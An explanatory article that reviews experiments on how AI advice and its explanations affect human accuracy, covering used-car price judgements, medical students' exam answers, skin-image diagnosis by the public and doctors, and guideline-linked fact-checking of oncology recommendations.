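A cleaner experiment would give everyone the same answer and vary only whether they see the reasons (see also "Medical students choosing a drug with explained and unexplained advice"). *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a study that Spitzer co-wrote, does this with used cars rather than patients. Its participants were 240 people in Germany and Austria who had bought or evaluated used cars, but not professionally. Each saw 16 listings from mobile.de, with photographs, specifications and an asking price, and decided whether each price was reasonable or too high. Three car experts determined the correct answers.

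OpenAI's GPT-5.1 judged each listing in advance and wrote a justification of one or two sentences. All participants saw the same verdicts, but only half saw the justifications. The researchers chose the listings so that the AI was right exactly 75% of the time.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 40.0% | 37.7% |

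The explanations made people more likely to accept right advice but barely changed their ability to reject wrong advice. The drop from 40.0% to 37.7% could easily be chance, and the data are also compatible with a small improvement. In the radiology experiment, the results follow much the same pattern when the chain of thought is compared with the plain diagnosis.

Taken at face value, the figures show a gain of 4.7 points when the AI is right and a loss of 2.3 points when it is wrong. Explanations like these would therefore raise average accuracy if the AI is right more than 33% of the time (2.3/7.0), as almost any AI that someone might consider using would be. As in the radiology experiment, the AI alone was more accurate than every group, so even the most accurate group, at 66.9%, would have done better by accepting all of the AI's advice.

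Judging a car's price is much less serious than diagnosing cancer, and the car explanations were far shorter than GPT-4's chains of thought. Buyers also can't check much of what they're told, such as a claim that the mileage is low for the price, if they don't know what similar cars cost. The radiologists had the training to judge whether a reason was sound, so one might expect them to catch more errors. They did reject wrong diagnoses more often than the car buyers rejected wrong verdicts, whether they saw the chains of thought or the short answers.

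The car experiment also tested a different kind of reason by showing some participants two additional verdicts, one based only on the photographs and one only on the specifications. When these agreed, people followed right advice 80.0% of the time, compared with 70.8% when the additional verdicts were hidden, but they rejected wrong advice only 25.0% of the time, compared with 37.5%. The researchers had made sure that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two verdicts agreed, so agreement did not make its advice more reliable. Both verdicts also came from the same model, so they were hardly independent opinions.

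This display raised accuracy by 9.2 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 12.5 points when the AI was wrong, so the two effects would cancel out if the AI were right 58% of the time. The AI was right 75% of the time, and the display raised average accuracy on these listings by 3.8 points. If the AI had been right half the time and people had reacted the same way, their accuracy would have fallen by 1.7 points.

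## Medical students choosing a drug with explained and unexplained advice

In an experiment in Wuhan, China, medical students received equally accurate advice with or without reasons. This made the effect of the explanations easier to isolate than in the radiology experiment, where GPT-4's diagnoses changed along with its explanations. The preprint *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the reasons helped when the advice was right and did harm when it was wrong.

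The 257 students were in their fourth to sixth year. Each answered 15 multiple-choice questions from a bank of 817 used in Chinese medical teaching and exams. The paper calls the questions prescription scenarios, though the instructions told students to choose among five diagnoses. The advice came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which answered 73.4% of the whole bank correctly. The students scored 61.7% on a separate test without AI.

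Students drew cards to decide which of four groups they joined. Two groups saw a single recommended answer, and two saw probabilities, such as 70% for B and 30% for A. In each pair, one group also saw a short explanation.

### Spreading 100 points over five answers

For each question, a student read the case and divided 100 points among the five options according to how likely she thought each was to be correct. She then predicted how certain she would be after seeing the advice, read the advice, and divided the points again. The difference between the two sets of points shows how much the advice changed her estimates, which the radiology experiment couldn't measure.

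The students earned money for each set of points, by a rule that makes honesty pay. The payment in yuan was

2 − the sum, over the five options, of (p − x)²

where p is the share of points on an option, and x is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others.

Suppose a student believes that option A has a 60% chance of being right and each other option has 10%. If she reports this honestly, she earns 1.80 yuan when A is right and 0.80 when it isn't, or 1.40 on average. If she exaggerates by putting all 100 points on A, she earns 2 yuan when A is right and nothing when it isn't, or 1.20 on average. The students took home an average of 108 yuan, about $15. Better final answers also increased a donation to patients with ALS, a fatal nerve disease.

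### What the reasons changed

Khanna and colleagues measure accuracy as the number of points on the correct answer, so the figures below are not shares of correct choices.

| | Without reasons | With reasons | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 87.4 | 93.7 | +6.3 | 4.9 to 7.7 |
| Advice wrong | 14.3 | 9.4 | −4.9 | −8.0 to −1.8 |

The break-even accuracy is 4.9/(6.3 + 4.9), or about 44%. GPT-4o's accuracy was 73.4%, well above that, and the average gain was 0.734 × 6.3 − 0.266 × 4.9, or about 3.3 points.

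The AI's reasons mattered most when the student and the AI disagreed. Students who started with a wrong answer and then got right advice finished with 74.6 points on the correct option without reasons and 88.4 with them. Students who started with the right answer and then got wrong advice finished with 35.7 points on the correct option without reasons and 21.3 with them. This second group had started with about 80 points on the correct option, according to an earlier draft by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, *AI Transparency Paradox*. Wrong advice without reasons therefore lowered their final score by about 44 points, and adding reasons lowered it by about 14 more.

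Scoring students by the points they put on the correct answer rewards boldness. Someone who is 73% sure of an answer gets the best average score by putting all 100 points on it. The explanations led students to concentrate their points more, whether the advice was right or wrong, so some of the 3.3-point gain may reflect boldness rather than better judgement.

The payment rule penalises unjustified certainty, so students' earnings are a useful second measure of whether the reasons helped. Earnings for the final answers can be calculated from the published averages. The reasons raised the payment by about 0.09 yuan when the advice was right and cut it by about 0.14 when it was wrong. By this measure, the advice must be right more than about 60% of the time for the reasons to raise earnings, and the average gain is smaller, at 0.03 yuan per question, or 2%.

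Students earned about 1.48 yuan per question with unexplained advice and about 1.51 with explained advice. A student who ignored her own medical knowledge, put 73 points on whatever the AI recommended and divided the rest evenly among the other options would have earned about 1.56.

### Adding probabilities

Khanna and colleagues predicted that stating the AI's uncertainty would make students less susceptible to a persuasive explanation, but found that it made them more susceptible.

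| How the AI gave its answer | Advice right, without and with reasons | Advice wrong, without and with reasons | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | 89.0 → 95.6 | 10.4 → 7.3 | 32% |
| Probabilities | 85.7 → 91.7 | 18.2 → 11.6 | 52% |

When the advice was wrong, students did 6.6 points worse with explanations than without them if they also saw probabilities, and 3.1 points worse if they didn't. Khanna and colleagues suggest that students treat a probability such as "70% B" as a weak signal until an explanation gives them a convincing story for it.

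But the probabilities helped when the advice was wrong. Students who saw them without reasons kept 18.2 points on the correct answer, compared with 10.4 for those who saw a single recommendation. Adding reasons removed almost half of this advantage, but students who saw probabilities with reasons still did better than those who saw a single recommendation with reasons.

The number of options shown may be a simpler cause than storytelling. According to the instructions, the advice contained either one or two options. If the groups with probabilities saw two, the second was probably sometimes right, and an explanation that favoured the first would have led students to give the second fewer points. Khanna and colleagues treat the two formats as equally informative, but they aren't if one also shows the AI's second choice.

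The difference between 6.6 and 3.1 could also be due to chance, because each figure has a standard error of more than two points. The paper's tables are inconsistent about how often the advice with probabilities was wrong, giving 516 of 1,935 answers in one place and 649 in another.

GPT-4o's own confidence was also a poor guide to which advice a student should doubt. In the roughly half of cases where it was most confident, it was right 74.4% of the time, barely more than its overall 73.4%.

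### Who gained and who lost

Khanna and colleagues divided the students by how accurate and how certain their first answers were, splitting each measure at the median.

| Students | Effect of reasons, advice right | Effect of reasons, advice wrong | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| More skilled, confident | +5.0 | −5.9 | +2.1 |
| More skilled, unsure | +3.6 | −12.4 | −0.7 |
| Less skilled, confident | +14.9 | −3.7 | +9.9 |
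| Less skilled, unsure | +4.8 | −3.0 | +2.7 |

(The averages assume advice that is right 73% of the time. The paper has +2.3 in the first row, which doesn't follow from its own formula, and its summary still gives +1.0 for the second, a figure left over from the earlier draft.)

Skilled students who were unsure of themselves lost the most when the advice was wrong, falling from 22.4 points to 10.0. This makes sense, because they often knew the right answer but didn't stick to it firmly. However, the overall loss of 0.7 points is too small to distinguish from zero, and Khanna and colleagues describe this part of the analysis as exploratory.

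They nevertheless recommend showing explanations only to less skilled doctors, which they say would gain 4.7 points, compared with 3.3 for showing them to everyone. But 4.7 is the average gain among the half who would see the explanations. The other half would gain nothing, so the average gain across all doctors would be about 2.3 points, less than if everyone saw the explanations.

The paper bases its dollar estimates on the same comparison. Khanna and colleagues assume 500 million AI-assisted diagnoses a year and a cost of $11,000 per error, and value universal explanations at $1.82 billion a year. But multiplying the number of diagnoses by the cost per error and by 3.3% gives about $180 billion. Neither figure is reliable, because the calculation treats points that students moved on exam questions as misdiagnoses prevented in real patients.

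### Fluent whether right or wrong

Khanna and colleagues argue that reasons make wrong advice more convincing because readers take a good explanation as a sign that the answer is right. A language model produces an explanation for its answer whether or not the answer is correct, so explanations for wrong answers should be, on average, as fluent as explanations for right ones. Readers therefore give the recommendation extra weight in both cases.

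Their model compares readers with someone who updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Let b be her belief in the recommended option before the advice, and a the accuracy she credits the AI with. If the AI's errors are spread evenly over the four other options, her new belief is

b × a / [b × a + (1 − b) × (1 − a)/4]

Suppose a student thinks drug A has a 60% chance of being the right choice and each of the other four has a 10% chance, and the AI recommends drug B. Her new beliefs depend on how accurate she thinks the AI is.

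| | Before the advice | AI treated as 73.4% accurate | AI treated as 88.2% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 30% | 15% |
| B | 10% | 55% | 77% |
| C, D and E, each | 10% | 5% | 3% |

In both cases she now favours B. At 73.4% she still takes A seriously and might order a test to decide between them, but at 88.2% she is much less likely to order one. If A was right, the extra trust halves her belief in the correct answer.

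Khanna and colleagues got the 88.2% by working backwards through the formula. They used each student's points before and after the advice to calculate how accurate she must have thought the AI was.

| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 83.9% | 88.2% |
| Advice wrong | 75.8% | 79.2% |

So by this standard, students already gave too much weight to advice without reasons. In the example, belief in B would reach 70% at 83.9%, and the reasons would add only the last 7 points. For wrong advice, the reasons would raise it from 58% to 63%.

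(The paper's own illustration is off. A student who goes from 30% to 85% on the recommended option is said to treat the AI as about 85% accurate, but the formula gives 77%.)

In the full model, an explanation multiplies the weight on the recommended option by e^(λq), where q is how good the explanation seems and λ is how strongly the reader responds to that. A factor of 2.7 would raise the student's chance of choosing that option from 55% to 77%. The factor measured by comparing explained with unexplained advice is much smaller, roughly 1.4 when the advice was right and 1.2 when it was wrong. The model predicts the same factor in both cases. Given the margins of error, the results are compatible with that prediction, but also with explanations being slightly more convincing when they are right.

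### What the model leaves open

Khanna and colleagues don't report any ratings of the explanations, so we can only assume that the right and wrong ones were equally fluent, and the experiment can't show that fluency persuaded the students. The medical content may have persuaded them, or the mere presence of a few lines of text. A control group given text that only restated the recommendation, like the one Warren and colleagues used, would have helped to separate these possibilities.

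The 73.4% benchmark is also uncertain. The instructions told students only that the AI's accuracy was above 70%, so a student could reasonably have guessed 80%. The formula also assumes that the AI's mistakes are independent of the student's. If both tend to get the same cases wrong, the student should give the advice less weight than the formula implies. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which radiologists neglected this overlap, although they gave AI predictions too little weight overall. The comparison between students with and without reasons doesn't depend on the benchmark.

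The reasons hardly changed students' ability to tell right advice from wrong, as measured by how accurate they thought the AI was. Without reasons, they rated its accuracy 8.1 points higher for right advice than for wrong, and with reasons 9.0 points higher. Khanna and colleagues claim that the reasons made students worse at telling the two apart, because students changed their points most after explained wrong advice. That measure is less fair because wrong advice contradicts a student's first answer more often, which leaves more points to move.

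### Four wrong answers

The results for wrong advice depend on very few questions. The 257 students gave 1,028 answers after wrong advice, exactly four each, so they probably all saw the same four mistakes. The published intervals account for differences between students but don't seem to account for the choice of questions. If one of the four explanations was unusually convincing, the harm from a typical wrong explanation could be considerably smaller than 4.9 points.

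Another experiment only partly supports this result. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomly assigned 111 novice medical students to receive different kinds of AI explanation or none. Misleading explanations reduced the students' accuracy, but correct ones did not significantly improve it.

The participants, whom Khanna and colleagues often call physicians, were medical students answering exam questions, and they could not examine a patient or order a test. Khanna and colleagues argue that busy doctors would be even easier to mislead. That is doubtful, because physicians' accuracy held steady when they were given wrong advice with an explanation in an experiment described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (see "Skin images judged by the public and by primary care doctors").

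The reported effect sizes also differ between versions of the paper. The earlier draft's abstract gives a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6, while its main text gives 6.0 and 4.4. Its table of results contains the later version's figures, 6.3 and 4.9, so the data haven't changed. The 6.0 and 4.4 come from a different statistical model and lead to nearly the same average gain, 3.2 points. The 4.3 and 4.6 don't match either analysis and are best ignored.

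### Confident wording

If readers take the style of an explanation as a sign of accuracy, changing only the style should change how they respond. Two experiments outside medicine tested this.

In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed 68 people answers to general questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. Each answer came with a step-by-step rationale, and some rationales ended with a sentence about the model's certainty, such as "I feel very certain about how I think about this question." The sentence added no evidence, but it affected how many people accepted the answer.

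| Last sentence of the rationale | Answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Certain | 96% |
| None | 91% |
| Unsure | 84% |

Half the rationales contained a deliberate error. In the published example, the flawed rationale places Miami in California but still reaches the correct conclusion that Miami isn't on the West Coast. People accepted 86% of answers with flawed rationales and 94% of the others. The experiment shows that a sentence expressing uncertainty can lead people to reject correct answers. But if all the answers were correct, as in this example, accepting them despite flawed rationales was sensible, and the experiment can't show whether a sentence expressing confidence leads people to accept wrong ones.

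Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, looked at whether a confident tone makes people less likely to notice errors. Each of 800 participants saw one picture of a social situation, with a model's reasoning about whether the behaviour in it was acceptable. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and introduced an omission, a contradiction or an invented detail into the rest. They also varied the tone by replacing words such as "might" with words such as "definitely".

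| Tone | Said the reasoning contained an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust in the system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

The confident tone made people less likely to report an error but didn't measurably change their agreement or trust. The three rates in the table average 46%, while participants reported errors in 58% of the flawed explanations on average, so the table must include reasoning without errors. The confident tone may therefore have prevented some false alarms as well as led people to miss some real mistakes.

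The two experiments had different results on whether confident wording changes what people accept. One possible reason is that Sun and colleagues' participants each saw all three versions and could compare them, while Park and colleagues' participants each saw only one. An explicit statement of certainty is also easier to notice than a few changed words. Moral judgements and trivia are both very different from prescribing, so a hospital could not use the numbers from either experiment.

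Park and colleagues' results for each type of error are probably more useful to someone reading a medical rationale. Participants reported an error in 69% of explanations with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but only 39% of those with an omission. They also reported errors in 16% of the intact explanations. The confident tone had its largest effect on omissions. When participants missed an error of any kind, they agreed with the verdict almost as much as people who had read an intact explanation.

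## Skin images judged by the public and by primary care doctors

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested how AI advice about skin images affected the judgments of 623 members of the public and 153 primary care doctors. Written explanations made the public more likely to follow the advice, whether it was right or wrong, and didn't measurably improve the doctors' accuracy.

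*Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026 under a new title, *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*. The journal abstract, which appears in Stanford University's *All Publications*, gives the same numbers of participants and overall pattern as the preprint. Columbia DBMI also repeats the preprint's two main figures for the public, a gain of about 13% and a loss of about 21%. The more detailed figures come from the preprint.

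### Twelve photographs and four kinds of advice

Members of the public had to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. They first learned the ABCDE rule, a checklist of warning signs: asymmetry, an irregular border, several colours, a diameter larger than a pencil eraser, and evolution over time. After two practice questions, each person judged 12 photographs from a pool of 82, half of which showed melanomas. The AI was right about exactly 10 of the 12.

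Some participants saw only the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map, three similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a few reasons in bullet points. The table shows how the advice changed participants' accuracy, in percentage points.

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
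| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The formats rank in the same order in every column. Those that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong, as you would expect if they differed mainly in how persuasive they were.

Compared with the diagnosis alone, the written explanation added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 points when it was wrong. The break-even accuracy is therefore 6.5/(4.8 + 6.5), or about 58%, compared with 44% in the students' prescribing experiment. At the AI's actual accuracy of 83.3%, the average gain from adding the text is 0.833 × 4.8 − 0.167 × 6.5, or 2.9 points, which matches the difference between the reported averages of 7.7 and 4.8.

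With only two possible answers, a loss of 6.5 points means that 6.5 more people in every hundred followed the wrong advice. The text therefore didn't help people tell good advice from bad. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, acknowledges in Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the average gain came from the AI's high accuracy. She explains that a wrong model hurt people's performance more than a right one helped it, but that the team had been able to train very good models.

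There is fairly good evidence that the text made people more responsive to the AI. It widened the gap between results with right and wrong advice by 11.3 points (95% interval 1.0 to 21.6), after adjustment for age, gender and other characteristics. But neither the gain with right advice nor the loss with wrong advice was statistically significant on its own, so the break-even accuracy is only a rough estimate.

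Across all formats, the AI raised the public's accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%, but copying its answers would have raised it to 83.3%. When the AI was wrong, people who read written explanations were also worse at judging which of their answers to doubt.

### When a mistake means a missed melanoma

In the 58% figure, a missed melanoma counts the same as an unnecessary appointment about a harmless mole. For every 1,000 photographs, this AI would be right on about 833 and wrong on about 167. Adding the text would prevent about 40 mistakes when the AI was right and cause about 11 when it was wrong. If the added mistakes were on average more than 3.7 times as bad as the prevented ones, the text would do more harm than good.

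If all 11 added mistakes were missed melanomas, all 40 prevented mistakes were unnecessary appointments, and a missed melanoma was five times as bad as an unnecessary appointment, the break-even accuracy would rise from 58% to 87%. An AI that was right 83.3% of the time would then no longer be accurate enough. If the added and prevented mistakes had the same mix of errors, the break-even accuracy would stay at 58%, because the greater harm of missed melanomas would apply equally to both groups.

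The real mix is unclear, because the separate results for moles and melanomas combine all four formats. Across those formats, the AI raised accuracy by 11.1 points on harmless moles but by only 0.5 points on melanomas, and the melanoma gain could easily be chance. So the AI mostly prevented false alarms. On melanomas, it seems to have misled people about as often as it helped them. An average gain in accuracy is therefore a poor reason to recommend such an app for finding cancer.

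Melanomas are also much rarer among the moles people photograph at home than they were in the experiment. In ordinary use, most of the AI's mistakes would probably be false alarms, and persuasive text would make more people believe them. Columbia DBMI points out that doctors would then have to work out what was wrong and talk patients out of a diagnosis they already believed.

### Reasons written by a second model

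An image classifier made the diagnoses, and GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images, wrote the explanations. The researchers sent GPT-4V each photograph with the classifier's diagnosis and asked it to explain the reason for that diagnosis to a lay person.

GPT-4V received only the picture and the classifier's diagnosis, with no information about how the classifier had reached it. Its text therefore couldn't report the classifier's computation. If it mentioned a feature that the classifier had used, this was only because the feature was also a plausible reason for the diagnosis. A language model that writes a credit letter can at least use the weights of the factors behind the decision.

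The heat maps and similar photographs did depend on the classifier's internal calculations, so the written explanation had the weakest connection to the classifier of the three. Yet it changed the public's answers the most.

The instructions to GPT-4V also discouraged doubt. It was told to follow the ABCDE rule, skip any criterion without visual evidence, and list only criteria it was certain of. It wasn't asked whether it agreed with the diagnosis. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this prompt may have made the explanations sound more confident.

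In one of their examples, the classifier labelled a photograph of a dysplastic nevus, a harmless mole that looks irregular, as melanoma. GPT-4V's explanation described the mole's symmetry, colour and border as signs of melanoma, with lines such as "The shape of one half does not match the other half."

A user can check that sentence against the photograph, and it may well be true, because dysplastic moles are often uneven. Xu and colleagues report that the explanations rarely contained invented signs but often cited criteria that were ambiguous or only partly present. A careful user could confirm every bullet point and still reach the wrong diagnosis. To judge what the uneven shape meant, she would need to know how often harmless moles are uneven, which the explanation didn't include.

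If the classifier had labeled the same mole harmless, GPT-4V might well have listed reasons for that diagnosis instead. An app could show explanations for both diagnoses side by side, which would at least reveal when the photograph could support either one. Xu and colleagues didn't test this.

Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and informativeness. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, written explanations improved the public's accuracy by about 9 points more than similar photographs and about 12 points more than heat maps. When the explanations were good, the differences were small. People seem to have found poor explanations harder to dismiss when they were written.

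Zewe also reports that the public found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. The preprint offers some support for this. Its statistical model implies that, when the AI was right, explanations that dermatologists rated poorly raised accuracy about 10 points more than those they rated well. But the preprint doesn't report a test of that difference, and the dermatologists agreed only moderately in their ratings. The poorly rated explanations may also have accompanied harder photographs, where people had more room to improve.

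### Primary care doctors

The doctors, who had been in practice for an average of six years, had a harder task. They looked at 12 photographs of skin conditions and typed as many as three possible diagnoses for each, most likely first. Most of the photographs showed one of four conditions: atopic dermatitis, a common form of eczema; pityriasis rosea, a rash that usually clears up by itself; Lyme disease; or cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a rare cancer. The doctors knew nothing else about the patients.

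Without AI, the doctors' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. The AI's advice raised this by about 21 percentage points, but advice with a written explanation did not help more than the AI's diagnosis alone.

| What doctors saw | Gain for first diagnosis | Gain for any of three diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | 25.8 points | 45.0 points |
| Heat map | 21.6 points | 48.8 points |
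| Similar photographs | 21.0 points | 43.8 points |
| Written explanation | 17.7 points | 36.9 points |

Zewe's report that clinicians performed best when they saw only the prediction is true only of their first diagnoses. Heat maps produced the largest gain when any of their three diagnoses could count as correct. For first diagnoses, written explanations improved accuracy by 8.1 points less than the plain diagnosis did (95% interval, 20.7 points less to 4.4 points more). The explanations may have made the AI less helpful, but the experiment was too small to show it.

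The instructions to GPT-4V may have contributed to this result. They described every picture in this part of the experiment as showing an inflammatory disease, even though one of the four main conditions is a cancer. The doctors also saw different explanations from the public, because GPT-4V wrote the doctors' versions for a medical reader.

One apparent benefit of written explanations was a stronger link between doctors' confidence and their accuracy. The correlation was 0.08 without AI and 0.49 with written explanations, and the link was stronger even when the AI was wrong. This could matter even if doctors' first guesses are no better, because a doctor who knows when she is likely to be wrong can refer the patient to a dermatologist. But the published statistics imply that the 0.49 correlation comes from only about 26 doctors.

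The AI also performed better in the doctors' experiment than it did on a broader set of photographs. The researchers chose the experiment's photographs so that the AI would be right about 79% of the time. On the broader set, its balanced accuracy, which gives each condition equal weight, was 47.8% for the four main conditions. Xu and colleagues point to an earlier experiment by Groh and colleagues in which an AI with 84% accuracy narrowed the gap between doctors' results on light and dark skin, while one with 47% accuracy widened it. The good results with the selected photographs might therefore not carry over to a clinic, where the AI could be less accurate.

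### Did the doctors really resist wrong advice?

Wrong advice barely affected the doctors' accuracy. The change was between zero and 2.1 points in every format and could easily have been chance. Xu and colleagues conclude that the doctors relied on their own training and resisted the AI's mistakes. Lead author Orson Xu says in Zewe's article that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, "so a bad explanation gets caught."

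This conclusion is much stronger than the evidence supports, because doctors who are right 11.5% of the time have very little accuracy to lose. Suppose a doctor thinks a rash is psoriasis, the AI wrongly suggests Lyme disease, and she switches to that answer. If the patient has eczema, both her answers are wrong and her accuracy stays the same, even though she followed bad advice.

The sample is also small. About 26 doctors answered on their own and then saw written explanations. Each saw an average of 2.5 wrong AI diagnoses, so together they would have given about 65 answers after wrong advice. If the doctors had started with their usual accuracy, only about seven of those answers would have been right before they saw the advice.

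A better measure would be how often doctors adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis after first giving a different one. The researchers could calculate this because they recorded the diagnoses each doctor typed. Until they do, we can reasonably say that wrong advice didn't lower these doctors' accuracy, but not that the doctors recognised it as wrong.

### Hospital clinicians and a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published an earlier trial in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2023. It tested clinicians whose accuracy started much higher and so could fall further. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants reviewed cases of respiratory failure with chest X-rays and decided whether the patients had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive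 pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition.

Without AI, the clinicians were correct about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points when it gave only its ratings and by 4.4 points when it also showed heat maps.

The researchers then tested models they had trained to be biased. One predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. The biased models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, and heat maps didn't help them regain it.

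The heat maps did give useful information about the models' mistakes. For the model that relied on age, they highlighted features such as low bone density and marked areas outside the lungs. A clinician who understood this had good reason to ignore the prediction of pneumonia. But a coloured patch shows only which part of an image influenced the prediction, not which feature the model used there or why it mattered. Jabbour says clinicians have to understand what an explanation means.

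The two experiments show different ways explanations can fail. The hospital clinicians saw evidence of how the model worked but didn't use it to reject bad advice. Members of the public in the mole experiment could easily understand the written reasons, but these contained no information about how the classifier worked.

The trial also gives reason to doubt that medical training reliably protects people from wrong AI advice. Its participants were clinicians too, and their accuracy fell by 11.3 points with the biased models. Those models may have been unusually misleading, but the clinicians' higher starting accuracy also made any harm much easier to detect.

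In other research on medical images, most of the benefit came from the AI's diagnosis rather than its explanation. A review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. Adding a heat map raised it to 88.5%, but that further gain was not statistically significant. *From algorithm performance to clinical value in AI-assisted skin cancer diagnostics* describes a study in which adding explanations to AI support raised clinicians' confidence but not their accuracy.

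According to *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a systematic review found 37 studies that applied explainable AI to images of skin cancer, but only three of them tested how the explanations affected people's performance or confidence.

### Medical students and deference

The public and the doctors did different tasks, so comparing their results doesn't show how much medical expertise matters. Xu and colleagues therefore also gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students. The students relied on the AI more than the doctors did, whether its advice was right or wrong.

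The researchers called a participant "deferential" if their final answers were correct only on photographs that the AI had also got right. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among doctors than among students (95% interval 0.4 to 13.0), and 7.3 points lower among participants who knew more about skin disease. Participants who did better on a short test of critical thinking were also less likely to be deferential.

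These results fit the idea that expertise helps people reject bad advice, but the definition of deference also captures lack of skill. A doctor who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a 74% chance of misdiagnosing every case the AI got wrong, assuming 2.5 such cases. The researchers would then call her deferential, although she had never followed the AI's advice.

The same problem affects another finding. Members of the public whom the researchers called deferential started with an accuracy of 65.8%, compared with 72.5% for the others. Xu and colleagues conclude that the people who most need help are also the easiest to mislead. That may be true, but weaker participants are more likely to fit the definition of deferential even if they ignore the AI. For example, someone who is right 60% of the time has a 16% chance of misjudging both of the photographs that the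 AI got wrong, compared with 4% for someone who is right 80% of the time.

The comparison with students is still useful because both groups saw the same kinds of cases. It suggests that clinical experience makes some difference, but how much is very uncertain. The doctors' data also include at least one person recorded as under 18, so either the recorded age is wrong or that person should not have been in the group.

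### Answering before or after the AI

Xu and colleagues also tested whether people should decide on an answer before seeing the AI's advice. They randomly assigned some participants to answer first without AI and then again with it. The others saw the AI's advice first, then reconsidered their answers after the researchers hid it.

The order made little difference to final accuracy. Members of the public who answered on their own first ended up 0.5 points more accurate (95% interval −1.7 to 2.6), while doctors who did so ended up 2.0 points less accurate (−9.1 to 5.0).

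The share of deferential participants was higher when the AI's advice came first, by an average of 8.4 percentage points among the public and by 19 points among doctors who saw written explanations. But the differences among the public were not statistically significant, and the researchers' fuller analysis found no significant difference among doctors. The 153 doctors were split into eight groups averaging 19 people, so 19 points is only about four doctors. The measure also has the weakness already described.

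The preprint's abstract nevertheless states that showing the AI's advice first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong, and its discussion calls the findings "clear evidence" for having clinicians answer first. The journal abstract is more cautious and fits the evidence better. It says that showing the diagnosis first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias", a tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Columbia DBMI still describes the effect on doctors as particularly strong.

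Entering a diagnosis before seeing the AI's could still be worthwhile. It takes little effort for someone checking a single mole, though a doctor with a full clinic might find it tiresome to do for every patient. Zewe suggests that the AI could then point out other conditions to consider, instead of writing a longer argument for one diagnosis. A doctor who had thought only of eczema could find a prompt to consider lymphoma useful, even if she needed a biopsy to decide between them.

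## Cancer treatment advice split into claims a clinician can check

People in the mole experiment could compare each written reason with the photograph, but nothing told them how often harmless moles look the same. Cancer doctors have more to check against, because medical societies publish guidelines on which treatment suits which patient. A program can break its advice into separate claims and link each one to a guideline passage. In *Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations for Oncology Decision Support* (2026), Adams, Marx and colleagues tested this format on 356 clinicians, and the share expressing trust rose from 26.9% to 66.5%.

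This very large increase in trust is good only if the advice warranted it, which depends partly on how well the method catches mistakes.

### From a recommendation to single claims

Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), who include several of the trial's researchers, describe the method in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*. An atomic fact is the smallest statement that makes sense alone and can be checked, such as "Trastuzumab is indicated for HER2-positive breast cancer".

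The program first finds the seven guideline passages closest to the doctor's question, and a language model, GPT-4o, writes an answer from them. The model then splits the answer into claims, typically about seven. For each claim, the program searches the guidelines again, and the model uses the new passages to label the claim true or false. The model rewrites false claims and checks them again, up to three times, then rewrites the whole answer. It can check facts about the patient against the doctor's question, since no guideline mentions them.

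In an invented example, a doctor asks about a 70-year-old man whose prostate cancer hasn't spread. His PSA, a blood marker, is 26, and he had a heart attack in the spring. The program recommends radiotherapy with six months of hormone therapy.

| Claim | What the program finds | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's PSA is 26 | The doctor's question gives this figure | True |
| A PSA above 20 makes the cancer high-risk | The guideline lists this as a sign of high risk | True |
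| Radiotherapy with hormone therapy is a standard treatment for high-risk cancer | The guideline recommends the combination | True |
| The hormone therapy should last six months | The guideline recommends two to three years for high-risk cancer | False |

The program would correct the last claim before the doctor saw it. If the program missed the mistake, she could still find it by opening the link, even if she didn't know the right duration by heart.

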